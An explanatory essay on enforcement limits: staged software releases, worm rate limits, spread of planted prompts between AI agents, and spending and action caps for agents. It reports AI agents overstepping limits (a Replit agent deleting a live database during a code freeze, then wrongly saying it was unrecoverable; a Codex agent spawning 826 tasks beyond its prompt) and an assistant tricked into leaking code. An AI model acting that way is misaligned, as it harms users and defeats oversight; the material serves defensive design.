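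A faster response would have been a poor substitute for a staged release. If the file spread at a steady rate, it reached about 109,000 computers a minute. Without stages, staff would have had to notice the crashes and withdraw the file within 47 seconds to keep the total to 85,000. With a first stage of 1%, the total would have stayed at 85,000 even if they had taken an hour, as long as the release did not widen in the meantime.

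That last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a computer that keeps crashing may send no error reports. If the release widened automatically whenever error reports were rare, 85,000 crashed machines that sent none might look healthy. The system therefore has to count the machines that stop responding. CrowdStrike measured its recovery this way, comparing the number of sensors online with the number before the update.

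The 85,000 computers would still have needed repair. Releasing an update in stages reduces the number of computers affected, but it does not help those in the first stage if the company cannot undo the update remotely.

Staging also delays protection against new attacks. Google advises companies to test only one update at a time, because overlapping tests make it harder to tell which update caused a problem. At 12 updates a day, each test could last two hours. That would have been more than enough time to catch this fault, but customers outside the first group would have had to wait two hours for every new detection rule.

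### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike now tries these files on its own systems first, then sends them to early adopters and later to other customers, waiting between stages. Customers can delay the files further or refuse them, and Meyers said CrowdStrike cannot override their choice. The company also corrected the number of values and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the sensor can now detect repeated crashes and automatically switch the computer to a safe mode. If this works as intended, even the first group should need far fewer repairs by hand.

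Meyers told the subcommittee that, as far as he knew, treating such files like code was not standard in the industry. But Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, noted that another security company, Symantec, had crashed Windows computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates in steps and developed a way to return a computer automatically to a working state.

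In September 2024 Microsoft met security companies to discuss common practices for releasing updates safely (*Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers*, 2024). The US government has closed its investigation into Delta Air Lines' disruption after the CrowdStrike outage, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. United Airlines has sued an insurer for refusing to pay a $5 million share of its claim for losses from the outage, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

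### A quota check that stopped Google Cloud

Google Cloud customers have quotas that limit how much they can use each service. A system called Service Control checks requests against these quotas and other policies. It runs separately in each region, so a fault in one region should not affect the others. But the regions share their policies, and a policy change reaches every region almost instantly.

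On May 29, 2025, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. According to Google's incident report, reproduced on the software company Ventrata's status page, the code went out region by region, but no policy used the new check during the rollout, so the faulty part never ran. On June 12 an automated update added a policy with blank fields. According to Google's report, as quoted by Willison (2025), this happened at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, and the policy spread worldwide within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control kept crashing and restarting in every region.

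The outage affected services including Gmail, Google Drive, Spotify and some from Cloudflare, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. Google acknowledged that it had not put the new check behind a *feature flag*, a switch that would have let it turn on the check one region at a time. With a flag, probably only the first region to use the check would have crashed.

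A quota is supposed to keep one customer from overloading a service that others need. Service Control enforces quotas by approving or rejecting requests, so when it crashed, even requests from customers well within their quotas failed. A single limit for a whole system is hard to evade because everything passes through it, but that also means its failure can stop the whole system.

Engineers can decide in advance what happens when a check breaks. A check that *fails closed* blocks everything, and one that *fails open* lets everything through. Failing open would have suited Google's quotas better, since a few hours of excessive use by some customers does less damage than a worldwide outage. According to TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, Google restored service by bypassing the quota check, which in effect made it fail open. A bank would usually want its payment limits to fail closed,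 because a thief or a faulty program could do a lot of damage in an hour without them.

### Restarting too quickly

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and deployed a "red button" to disable the faulty check within 40, according to Cybersecurity News. Most regions recovered within two hours. Recovery took longer in us-central1, one of the larger regions, because many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overwhelmed the database that held the policies.

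The missing protection was a rate limit on restarts, which engineers call *randomized exponential backoff*. A program that gets no answer waits a random time before trying again, and doubles the maximum wait after each failure. Suppose 10,000 programs restart together and the database can answer 500 requests a second. If they all retry every second, the database receives thousands of requests a second and may answer hardly any. Once the average wait has grown to 32 seconds, they send about 310 requests a second, which the database can handle.

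Google's status page also depended on the affected systems, which delayed the first notice to customers by about an hour, according to BTW Media's *One policy every region*. Any tool for stopping or reporting a failure has to keep working during that failure.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two outages in late 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the first lasted about two hours and ten minutes on November 18, and the second affected 28% of the applications it serves for about 25 minutes on December 5. One began with a data file for detecting bots and the other with a control setting. Like CrowdStrike and Google, Cloudflare released its code in stages but let the data the code relied on spread immediately.

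According to Cloudflare's 2026 *Code Orange* update, most configuration changes now spread gradually, with automatic checks and rollback. If the bot detector cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one, and if that is unavailable too, it fails open. For one major system, Cloudflare sends updates to customers on its free plan first. This limits the damage to the business but leaves those customers with most of the risk of a bad update.

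### Waymo's limits by place and road

Waymo restricts its driverless taxis to an *operational design domain*, the places and conditions in which they may drive. In California, it needs official permission to expand this domain. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved a larger area in Northern California on November 21, 2025, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Waymo Operational Design Domain Map*. In August 2026, the commission approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new type of vehicle in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

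One such extension was to freeways, where Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a freeway construction zone. This happened five more times on April 19, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety agency. After 13 such incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, Waymo suspended freeway rides and recalled about 4,000 cars, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It was the company's sixth recall.

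Waymo had also just paused its service in Atlanta after several of its cars had trouble with floodwater, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Because Waymo limits its cars by city and road type, it could withdraw them from one city, or from all freeways, without shutting down the whole service.

A small first group of cars might not have revealed the problem in time. Waymo's cars drive through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business, and the recall report lists six failures in the nine days from April 11 to 19. At that rate, 1% of the fleet would have taken about 150 days on average to have one failure. Closed ramps are rare, so a company has to test its software on them deliberately instead of waiting for a few cars to encounter one.

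### One driver in thousands of cars

Waymo's cars share much of their software, so one update can improve thousands of them. This makes them far easier to correct than human drivers, who each have to learn separately. But the cars also share their errors, as the five incidents on April 19 suggest, and a bad update could give all of them a new error overnight. Human drivers make many mistakes too, but they seldom make the same one at the same time.

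Waymo can restore an earlier version of its software after a crash, but that does not undo an injury. So a staged rollout of driverless cars works best if the company treats near misses and missed road signs as failures, without waiting for a crash. According to NHTSA, Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on April 20, the day after five of them occurred.

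## Rate limits against computer worms

In a staged rollout, the company decides how many machines receive a fault. A computer *worm* is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, so the number of affected machines grows without anyone deciding it. In the early 2000s worms began to spread faster than people could react, and researchers tried to slow them with a rate limit on each machine. The limit worked well where it was installed, but worms kept spreading from machines without it, so partial coverage delayed an outbreak but didn't limit its final size. Much the same reasoning applies to harmful instructions that AI agents pass on to one another.

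### Ten minutes in January 2003

The Slammer worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated its early growth using data from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, which recorded every packet it received. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

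The worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a fix the year before, but many owners had not installed it. Each infected machine sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses, about 4,000 a second on average, without waiting for replies. Code Red, a 2001 worm that did wait for replies, took 37 minutes to double the number of machines it had infected.

Slammer's traffic alone overloaded networks and forced airlines to cancel flights, though the worm did not delete or steal anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) also mentions failures of Bank of America cash machines and of emergency call terminals in Bellevue, Washington. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could.

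### The virus throttle

A machine infected with a fast worm contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one contacts few, and mostly the same ones again. Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed a rate limit based on this difference.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a throttle that keeps a list of the last five machines a computer has contacted and lets the computer contact those without limit. A request to contact any other machine may have to wait in a queue, from which the throttle releases one new destination per second.

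Someone who opens a web page usually notices no delay, but might wait an extra second or two. When researchers at Hewlett-Packard installed the throttle on their own machines, nobody reported slower connections. A worm that tries 200 new addresses a second, however, adds 199 requests to the queue every second. After one minute the queue holds almost 12,000 requests, and the latest would wait more than three hours. Because the throttle delays connections instead of refusing them, it does little damage if it mistakenly slows a harmless program.

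A long queue is also a sign of infection. Twycross and Williamson therefore added a circuit breaker that blocks all new connections once 100 requests are waiting. It stopped Nimda, a real worm, within a quarter of a second, after a single connection had got through. A test worm that tried 20 addresses a second took about five seconds to stop and made five connections.

They then released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 machines. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With three-quarters throttled, it infected only about half the machines in the same time and had still not reached all 16 after 70 minutes. When every machine had a throttle, it could not spread.

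### The arithmetic of partial coverage

Early in an outbreak, almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected, so each infected machine finds new victims at a steady rate. Write b1 for that rate without a throttle, b2 for the rate with one, and q for the share of machines that have throttles. The worm infects both kinds of machine equally easily, so a share q of the infected machines have throttles too. The average rate is then

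growth rate = (1 − q) × b1 + q × b2

Suppose 80% of machines have a throttle that slows the worm a hundredfold. The growth rate falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208, or about 21% of its original value. Slammer's doubling time would rise from 8.5 seconds to about 41 seconds.

A stricter throttle on the same machines hardly helps. Limiting each to one new machine per second, about 4,000 times slower than Slammer's average, raises the doubling time only from 41 to 42 seconds at 80% coverage, because nearly all the remaining growth comes from the other 20%. Brumley, Liu and colleagues (2005) point out in *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* that even a perfect throttle, which stops every machine that has it from spreading the worm, slows the worm only by a factor of 1/(1 − q) at coverage q. That factor is two at 50% coverage and ten at 90%.

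The growth levels off when the worm runs out of victims. If one of V vulnerable machines is infected at the start and the growth rate is b, the standard model gives

infected machines after time t = V ÷ (1 + (V − 1) × e^(−bt))

where e is about 2.718. The table applies this to a worm with Slammer's initial speed, 75,000 vulnerable machines and a throttle that slows it a hundredfold.

| Machines with a throttle | Doubling time | Infected after 5 minutes | Infected after 1 hour |
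|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 seconds | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 50% | 17 seconds | 57,000 | 75,000 |
| 80% | 41 seconds | 160 | 75,000 |
| 95% | 2.4 minutes | 4 | 75,000 |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 2 | 340 |
| 100% | 14 minutes | 1 | 19 |

The throttle only slows the worm. Even if every machine had one, the worm would infect 90% of them in less than five hours. The throttle's value therefore depends on how soon a cure arrives. A filter that blocked the worm everywhere after five minutes would save almost all the machines if 80% had throttles, but one that took an hour would come too late even if 95% had them.

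The real Slammer spread more slowly than the first row suggests. In the model, it infects 90% of the machines in less than three minutes. The real worm's traffic soon clogged the networks it needed to spread, so congestion in effect acted as an unplanned rate limit.

### Who benefits from a throttle

Brumley and colleagues found that machines with throttles were just as likely to become infected as those without, because a throttle restricts only outgoing traffic. Owners therefore have little reason to install one, which is a serious weakness for a defense that needs almost complete coverage.

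Slammer was a partial exception. According to Moore and colleagues, most of the disruption came from infected machines that saturated their own organization's internet connection. A company with throttles would have had just as many infected machines, but it would probably have stayed online. Throttles would not give owners this benefit against a worm that spread quietly and deleted their files a day later.

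Putting the limit in the network instead of on each machine can avoid the incentive problem. A limit on a *backbone router*, which forwards traffic between large parts of the internet, can slow a worm about as much as throttles on all the machines whose traffic the router carries. Installing limits on a few of these routers is much easier than persuading thousands of owners to throttle their machines. The router is a shared enforcement point, like the single budget for 10,000 invoice programs in the first section.

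*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) cites a study by Wong and colleagues that compared rate limits on individual machines, local networks and core routers. These limits slowed fast worms but did not work against slow ones.

A worm's author can avoid the throttle's delays by having the worm try only one new address every two seconds, which is below the limit. If the worm could infect 360,000 machines, as Code Red could, the number of infected machines would double about every four and a half hours and reach 90% of the total in about four days, even if every machine had a throttle.

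### A cap on the total number of attempts

Sellke and colleagues proposed a cumulative cap instead. Each machine may contact up to a fixed number of different addresses over several weeks or months, at any speed.

Capping the number of addresses each infected machine can try works because a worm that guesses addresses mostly misses. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 360,000 machines vulnerable to Code Red, about one guess in 11,930 would find a victim. If each infected machine can make at most M guesses and each guess succeeds with probability p, the machine infects M × p others on average. The outbreak eventually dies out if M × p is 1 or less, so the cap can be as high as 1/p. That is 11,930 guesses for Code Red and 35,791 for Slammer (if 120,000 machines were vulnerable). A machine infected with Slammer would have reached the cap in about nine seconds.

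With a cap of 10,000 attempts, a machine infected with Code Red would infect 0.84 others on average, and an outbreak that began with one machine would end after about six machines were infected. Sellke and colleagues calculated a 99% chance that fewer than 360 machines, or 0.1% of those at risk, would be infected. The cap would also stop the slow worm, which would use up its 10,000 attempts in less than six hours. Traffic records from a research laboratory suggested that this cap would rarely affect normal users.

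Unlike the throttle, this cap can keep an outbreak small without a cure, but only if nearly every machine has it. At the rate that Brumley and colleagues give for Code Red, an uncapped machine would infect about 43 others in a day. If one machine in 100 had no cap, the average number of new infections per machine would be

0.99 × 0.84 + 0.01 × 43 = 1.26

and the outbreak would grow. Someone also has to clean the infected machines before the count resets, or they can start again.

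The calculation also assumes that the worm guesses at random. Brumley and colleagues considered worms that carry a *hit list* of vulnerable machines and waste no attempts on others. Such a worm could infect almost 10,000 machines with 10,000 attempts, and stopping it would require a cap of about one attempt per machine.

### Prompts that spread between AI agents

Instructions written in ordinary language can spread in a similar way. In a *prompt injection*, an AI model reads text that someone else has planted, such as in an email, and follows it as if its user had written it. The injection can spread by itself if it makes the model repeat the text in messages that other AI agents read.

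*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites two demonstrations of such self-replicating prompts. Cohen and colleagues showed them spreading among email assistants that look up stored documents when they write, and Lee and Tiwari showed them in systems of cooperating agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) warns that testing each agent separately is not enough, because individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. The paper describes itself as anticipatory because many of the threats it discusses are possible in principle but not yet common.

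The condition for an outbreak is the same as for Code Red, with the number of agents that read a message replacing the number of guesses. Suppose each compromised agent posts one message, and one reader in eight follows the planted instructions. If ten agents read each message, each compromised agent compromises 1.25 others on average, and the outbreak can grow. If five read it, the average is 0.63, and the outbreak dies out.

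Wang and Saxena used published success rates for prompt injections to estimate how close current models are to the threshold for an outbreak. They found that one compromised agent can start an outbreak through a channel with ten readers, even with the leading model that best resisted injections in LivePI, a prompt injection test. Better resistance helps, but a model that is safe enough for an agent with three correspondents may not be safe enough for one that posts to a busy channel.

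A limit on how many readers each agent can reach, similar to the cap that Sellke and colleagues proposed, could keep the average number of new infections per infected agent below one. The limit would have to count all of an agent's messages over a long period, because ten messages to five readers each give the injection 50 chances to succeed. It would also need to apply to nearly every agent, which is feasible on a platform that carries all of the agents' messages but much harder when they communicate by ordinary email.

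The virus throttle would be less useful here than it was against Slammer. It detects a worm by its many attempts to contact unfamiliar machines, but an email assistant already has an address book of people who will read its messages, which is similar to a worm's hit list. An injection that spread only through replies to regular contacts might not produce any unusual traffic.

It may also take longer to find a way to block planted instructions, because they travel in the same emails and chats as legitimate requests and an attacker can word them in many ways. Slammer was easy to filter because its traffic looked distinctive and few other programs needed the same channel. According to Moore and colleagues, if Slammer had used the channel for web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

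### When every agent reads the same news

A false message can also reach many agents at once, without passing from one to another. Wang and Saxena showed three language models a fake headline about a stock they held, and each model sold its whole position. The models did the same with past hoaxes, including a fake press release from 2000 that had cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

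The two researchers then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because they all sold everything within one decision cycle. A throttle on messages between the agents would have made no difference, since they did not need to communicate. By comparison, the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026, although these do not all hold the same stock.

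Falling prices could also spread the selling, even without an attacker. When 400 agents used a model that tended to sell as prices fell, a crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Each sale lowered the price the other agents saw, so the agents reacted to one another through the price.

The single-stock trading pause that US exchanges introduced after the 2010 crash did not trigger in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. Limits on the agents themselves worked better. An automatic order freeze that did not wait for the model to respond, combined with hard loss limits outside the model, prevented both the headline crash and the deeper fall. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs, and none describes such a freeze. Seven have published code, but that code never enforces a loss or position limit outside the model.

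## Spending and action limits for AI agents

Each request an AI agent makes to a language model costs money, and some agents can also buy things. An agent that keeps retrying a failed task can run up a large bill before anyone notices. A cap on total spending prevents this if something outside the agent enforces it. But the cap does little to stop cheap, destructive actions, such as the command a coding agent used to delete a live database in July 2025.

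### A loop that cost $50,000

A financial services company used an AI agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. One record contained a corrupted null value (a damaged blank entry), and the agent's formatting tool failed on it. The agent kept trying to fix the record without stopping or asking for help, and in under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid requests to online services, costing about $50,000. The loop also disrupted live transactions. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details.

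These figures imply about 250 requests a minute at roughly $3.33 each. If the agent worked at a steady pace, different limits would have changed the first hour as follows.

| Limit | Requests in the first hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 minutes of running time | 2,500 | $8,300 |
| 10 requests a minute | 600 | $2,000 |
| 50 requests per task | 50 | $167 |
| $100 per task | 30 | $100 |

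The rate limit is the only one of these that would not have ended the loop.

Some loops also run too slowly to trigger a rate limit. Ye and Tan describe a research system with four agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days in late 2025. The bill was $47,000, nearly as much as the accounting agent's, but the two research agents spent about $3 a minute, while the accounting agent spent more than $800 a minute. A $100 cap would have stopped the accounting agent after about seven seconds and the two research agents after about 34 minutes.

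The cap would have done less to limit the disrupted transactions, because the accounting agent could write directly to the company's billing databases and $100 still pays for 30 attempts. Churchill argues that such an agent should only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies.

### Where to enforce a budget

Most software for building agents already includes some limits. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and Amazon Bedrock. All eight could limit an agent's running time and number of rounds. All but one fully supported limits on *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. None offered a budget in money. Developers can convert a money budget into a token limit, but the conversion fails if the agent switches to a model with a different price. Ten million tokens cost $100 at $10 per million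 and $500 at $50 per million.

A budget can serve as an alert to a person or as a hard limit, and Google Cloud now offers customers both. For AI agents, a third option is to state the remaining budget in the agent's instructions, which Ye and Tan call soft enforcement. This often helps, because a model can write shorter answers or skip optional steps when little is left. But Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded tight stated budgets. For hard enforcement, a separate program adds up what the agent has used after each action and halts the agent when the budget is gone, whatever the model does.

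That program protects only against the agent it controls. Thieves who steal a company's *API key*, the password that its software uses to reach a model, can send requests from their own computers without using the company's agent software. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some companies have lost more than $100,000 in a single day to stolen access. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 worth of credits. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that nobody noticed for weeks, though METR was not paying for the credits. A cap that the model's provider enforces on each key would cover both a runaway agent and a thief, because both send their requests through the provider.

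Agents that shop also need an enforcement point for payments. In September 2025 Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a customer signs a digital *mandate* that merchants and payment companies can verify. A customer who is present signs for a particular basket at a particular price. If the agent will buy something later, such as concert tickets when they go on sale, the customer signs the conditions beforehand, including a maximum price. Visa and Mastercard announced their own schemes for agents that year, which give the agent a substitute for the card number and let customers restrict what the agent may spend.

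The spending ceiling in a mandate doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. If a fraudulent website tricks an agent into offering $500 for tickets under a $200 mandate, the payment company can refuse the payment. But the company cannot tell whether $200 is a fair price or whether the tickets are real. Like any transaction cap, the ceiling also doesn't limit total spending across several mandates.

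### Overshoot

Even a hard spending limit can be exceeded. The cost of a request to a model depends on how much text the model writes, so the exact amount is known only when the answer is complete. A program that compares past spending with the budget will allow another request even when only a cent is left.

Write B for the budget, c for the highest possible cost of one request, and n for the number of workers (copies of the agent) that draw on the same budget at once. Each worker may start a request as long as the recorded total is below B. When the total crosses B, up to n requests can have been in progress, including the one that crossed it. So

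total spending < B + n × c

With a budget of $100 and requests that cost up to $4, one worker can spend almost $104, and 25 workers together can spend almost $200.

Agents can also start additional workers themselves. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that an experimental version of OpenAI's coding agent Codex launched 826 parallel tasks from a single prompt on July 10, 2026. The prompt asked it to check a user interface, but the agent went on to work on servers, login systems and the software's release. It used an estimated $78,000 of tokens, with no spending cap or alert in place. That is about $94 per task, so a $100 cap on each task would have allowed the whole amount. A shared budget of $100 would have stopped the tasks much sooner, but 826 workers making $4 requests at once could still have exceeded it by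 about $3,300.

The remedy is for the program to reserve the highest possible cost before sending each request, then return the difference once it knows the actual cost. It can calculate the maximum because it knows the length of the input and can cap the length of the answer. It has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, or two workers could both claim the last $4. US brokers similarly count orders as soon as they enter them, without waiting for a trade.

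With reservations, spending never exceeds $100, but some of the budget sits idle. If a request can cost up to $4 but usually costs 40 cents, 25 requests in progress reserve the whole $100 although they will probably use only $10, and the next worker has to wait. Ye and Tan want model providers to build in such reservations, along with a way to interrupt an answer midway and keep the part already written.

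### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan's *Agent Contracts* proposes putting an agent's limits into a formal agreement that software can enforce. A contract has seven parts, written C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Inputs | A code repository and the number of a proposed change |
| O | Output and minimum quality | A review that identifies at least 80% of the issues correctly |
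| S | Tools and skills the agent may use | Data analysis but no payments |
| R | Budget for each resource | 100,000 tokens, 50 calls, 10 rounds, $5 |
| T | Start and maximum duration | 10 minutes from activation |
| Φ | Weighted conditions for success | All items processed, accuracy above 95% |
| Ψ | Events that end the contract | Any budget used up, time over, cancellation |

The budgets in R apply separately, so an agent that has used its 50 calls must stop even if it has spent only $1. Every contract ends in one of four recorded states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside.

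An agent can issue contracts to helpers if their combined budgets fit within its own. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens, holds back 10% as a reserve and divides the rest equally among three helpers, so that each gets 30,000. If the first finishes after using 12,000, its other 18,000 join the reserve in a common pool, which then holds 28,000 for helpers that need more. A helper can also issue contracts to its own helpers, but their budgets must come out of its 30,000. Under this rule, 826 tasks would have had to share the budget of the task that started them.

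The two researchers tested the design on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models. In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for revisions. With a contract, the pair had a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and their instructions included running updates on both limits. Without a contract, they had up to six rounds and no token limit. Average token use was 90% lower with the contract, at 3,461 tokens compared with 34,606.

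The token cap itself can't have produced this saving, because no run came near it. The reported variance of token use under contract was 10.1 million, and a single run that reached the 50,000-token cap would have added about 31 million to that. The saving must have come from the limit on rounds and the budget information in the instructions. Requests to the model halved, from 9 to 4.5 per problem, and the average tokens per request fell by about 80%. The experiment introduced the round limit and the budget information together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

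The agents also solved fewer problems under contract, 37 instead of 42. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 70 problems the test could easily have missed a real loss. Another experiment shows more clearly that tight limits lower success rates. On 50 logic puzzles, a model with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, and one with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning solved 86%. The 30-second limit cut off about a quarter of the attempts.

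The hard limit took effect once, in an experiment in which three agents researched, analyzed and reported on 50 topics. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the program halted it, an overshoot of 40%. Ye and Tan report no violations of the budget-sharing rule in this experiment, but they checked only that the budgets *allocated* to the agents never exceeded the total. If every agent overshot by 40%, the allocations would still comply while the system used 140,000 tokens on a total budget of 100,000.

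### A worst case calculated before the run

A company that wants to know the most a task could cost also has to account for repeated work. Suppose one agent writes a program, a second tests it and a third writes the manual. If the third finds a fault, the program may have to go back to the first. The earlier agents then get a fresh set of attempts, so a limit on attempts no longer guarantees that the work ends.

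Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, solve this with a single limit on repairs for the whole system. Each step consists of a worker, an independent check that the worker cannot alter, and a maximum number of attempts. Write m₁, m₂ and so on for those maximums, and R for the number of times that any later step may send work back. Then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + …)

With three steps of up to four attempts each and two repairs, the system makes at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. If each attempt can cost at most $2, the task can cost at most $72, and the operator can calculate this limit before starting the task.

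The proof tracks how many repairs and attempts are left. Each attempt reduces the number of attempts left. A repair restores attempts but reduces the number of repairs left, which never increases, so the process has to end. Separate repair limits for each step would not guarantee this, because two steps could then send work back to each other forever without either reaching its limit.

Multiplying the number of attempts by a price per attempt gives the maximum spend only if each attempt has a firm spending ceiling, since one attempt may involve many requests to a model. The system therefore enforces the ceiling during each attempt as well as between attempts. It also reserves part of the budget so that an agent that runs out can still write a handover note.

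Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that, in their design, every run ends and the system never reports a task as done unless its log contains the independent check's verdict on every step. The agent's own claim to have finished has no effect. They tested the rest of the software but did not prove it correct, and a verdict in the log can still be wrong.

When the researchers examined their own work, they found six limits that were written down but not enforced, even though they had specifically tried to avoid this defect. One was an assumption in one of their mathematical propositions. Knight Capital's $2 million account limit had the same defect. An operator can test for it by setting a limit of $1 and running a task that costs $2.

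They also found 47 checks that could pass because the thing to be checked was missing. For example, a check for errors in a file finds none if the agent has deleted the file. The task then counts as complete on the first attempt, well within the agent's budget.

### A deletion that cost almost nothing

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which no changes are allowed, and had repeatedly told the agent not to alter anything without permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

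A command that deletes a database is one line long, and a model can write it for a few cents at most, so no reasonable cap on money, tokens or steps would have blocked it. The code freeze was soft enforcement because it existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and the agent could still access the live database. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones. This separation is a hard limit, since an agent working on the development copy cannot reach the live data.

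An AI agent can also leak data while spending little money. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorized security exercise. They gave it access to an account they controlled on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and the assistant copied confidential code to that account. Every step was within its permissions, because it was allowed to read the code and GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites.

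### Capping the consequence of an action

Limits can cap the damage an action can do instead of its price, which can be called *bounded action authority*. The simplest way is to withhold permissions. In an Agent Contract, an agent hired to analyze data cannot make payments even if it has technical access to the payment system. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to give each security agent a single stage of the work, such as detecting attacks or recovering from them, instead of having one agent do everything. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, treats an agent's access and the controls on its actions as part of the risk, along with the model's abilities.

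Some agents need permission to take actions that can cause harm. An agent's job may be to delete outdated records, for example. These agents need a numerical limit, preferably a cumulative cap such as 100 deleted records or 20 email recipients a day.

Limits on an agent's actions work better when software can measure an action's consequences beforehand. Payments are easy to limit because the amount is part of the instruction. Database deletions are slightly harder. A program can carry out a deletion provisionally, check how many records it affected, and cancel it if there are more than 100. Commands that remove an entire table usually return no such count, so the program has to look up the table's size first or forbid them.

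But a limit on the number of records does not account for their importance. One record may hold an old address and another the tax rate that the company applies to every invoice. An email to one person can reveal a password that gives access to the whole system. The Mandiant test would have stayed within a limit on the number of destinations, because the code went to only one. The important fact was who controlled the account, which the list of approved sites did not record.

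The agent is a poor source for the missing information. Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored, so a rule that allowed only reversible deletions could not have relied on its answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a related weakness, which they call *self-attestation*, in three checks in their own software. Each check used a value supplied by the thing it was examining. A consequence limit needs facts from another source, such as a backup system that confirms it has a recent, working copy.

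Actions can also be harmless one at a time and harmful together. Switching off backups destroys no data, and a deleted table can be restored from a good backup. But an agent that switches off backups and then deletes a table can cause a permanent loss, so deletions need a stricter limit once backups are off. To enforce that limit, the program must track the state of the whole system, which is much harder than counting records.

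Harm can also build up slowly through many ordinary decisions. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point out that the automatic rules used in trading restrict what a system may do but do not detect whether its way of deciding has drifted since the firm approved it. They give the example of a fraud detector that learns to reject too many honest customers from one group because nobody reviewed how it weighs false alarms against missed fraud. If each rejected payment were only $30, a limit on the value of any single decision would never trigger, and the firm would have to compare rejection rates across groups to see the harm.

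When software can't estimate the damage an action might do, it can sometimes make the action reversible. A database can hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, and an email system can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them. Neither helps once someone has read a leaked secret. The remaining option is to ask a person to approve actions above some threshold, but an agent that works all day can generate hundreds of requests, and the reviewer may approve them without checking each one. The Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings at once while reviewing a single order.

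## Staged release of AI models and limits on access to them

A spending cap restricts one customer's agent. The model's developer can also control who uses the model and when by releasing it in stages. OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small group of users in April 2025, but the trial missed a serious fault because the users liked it. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026 to give software owners time to repair their systems. These limits work only while nobody else has a copy of the model, and most do not apply to the developer's own staff.

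### What the stages can reveal

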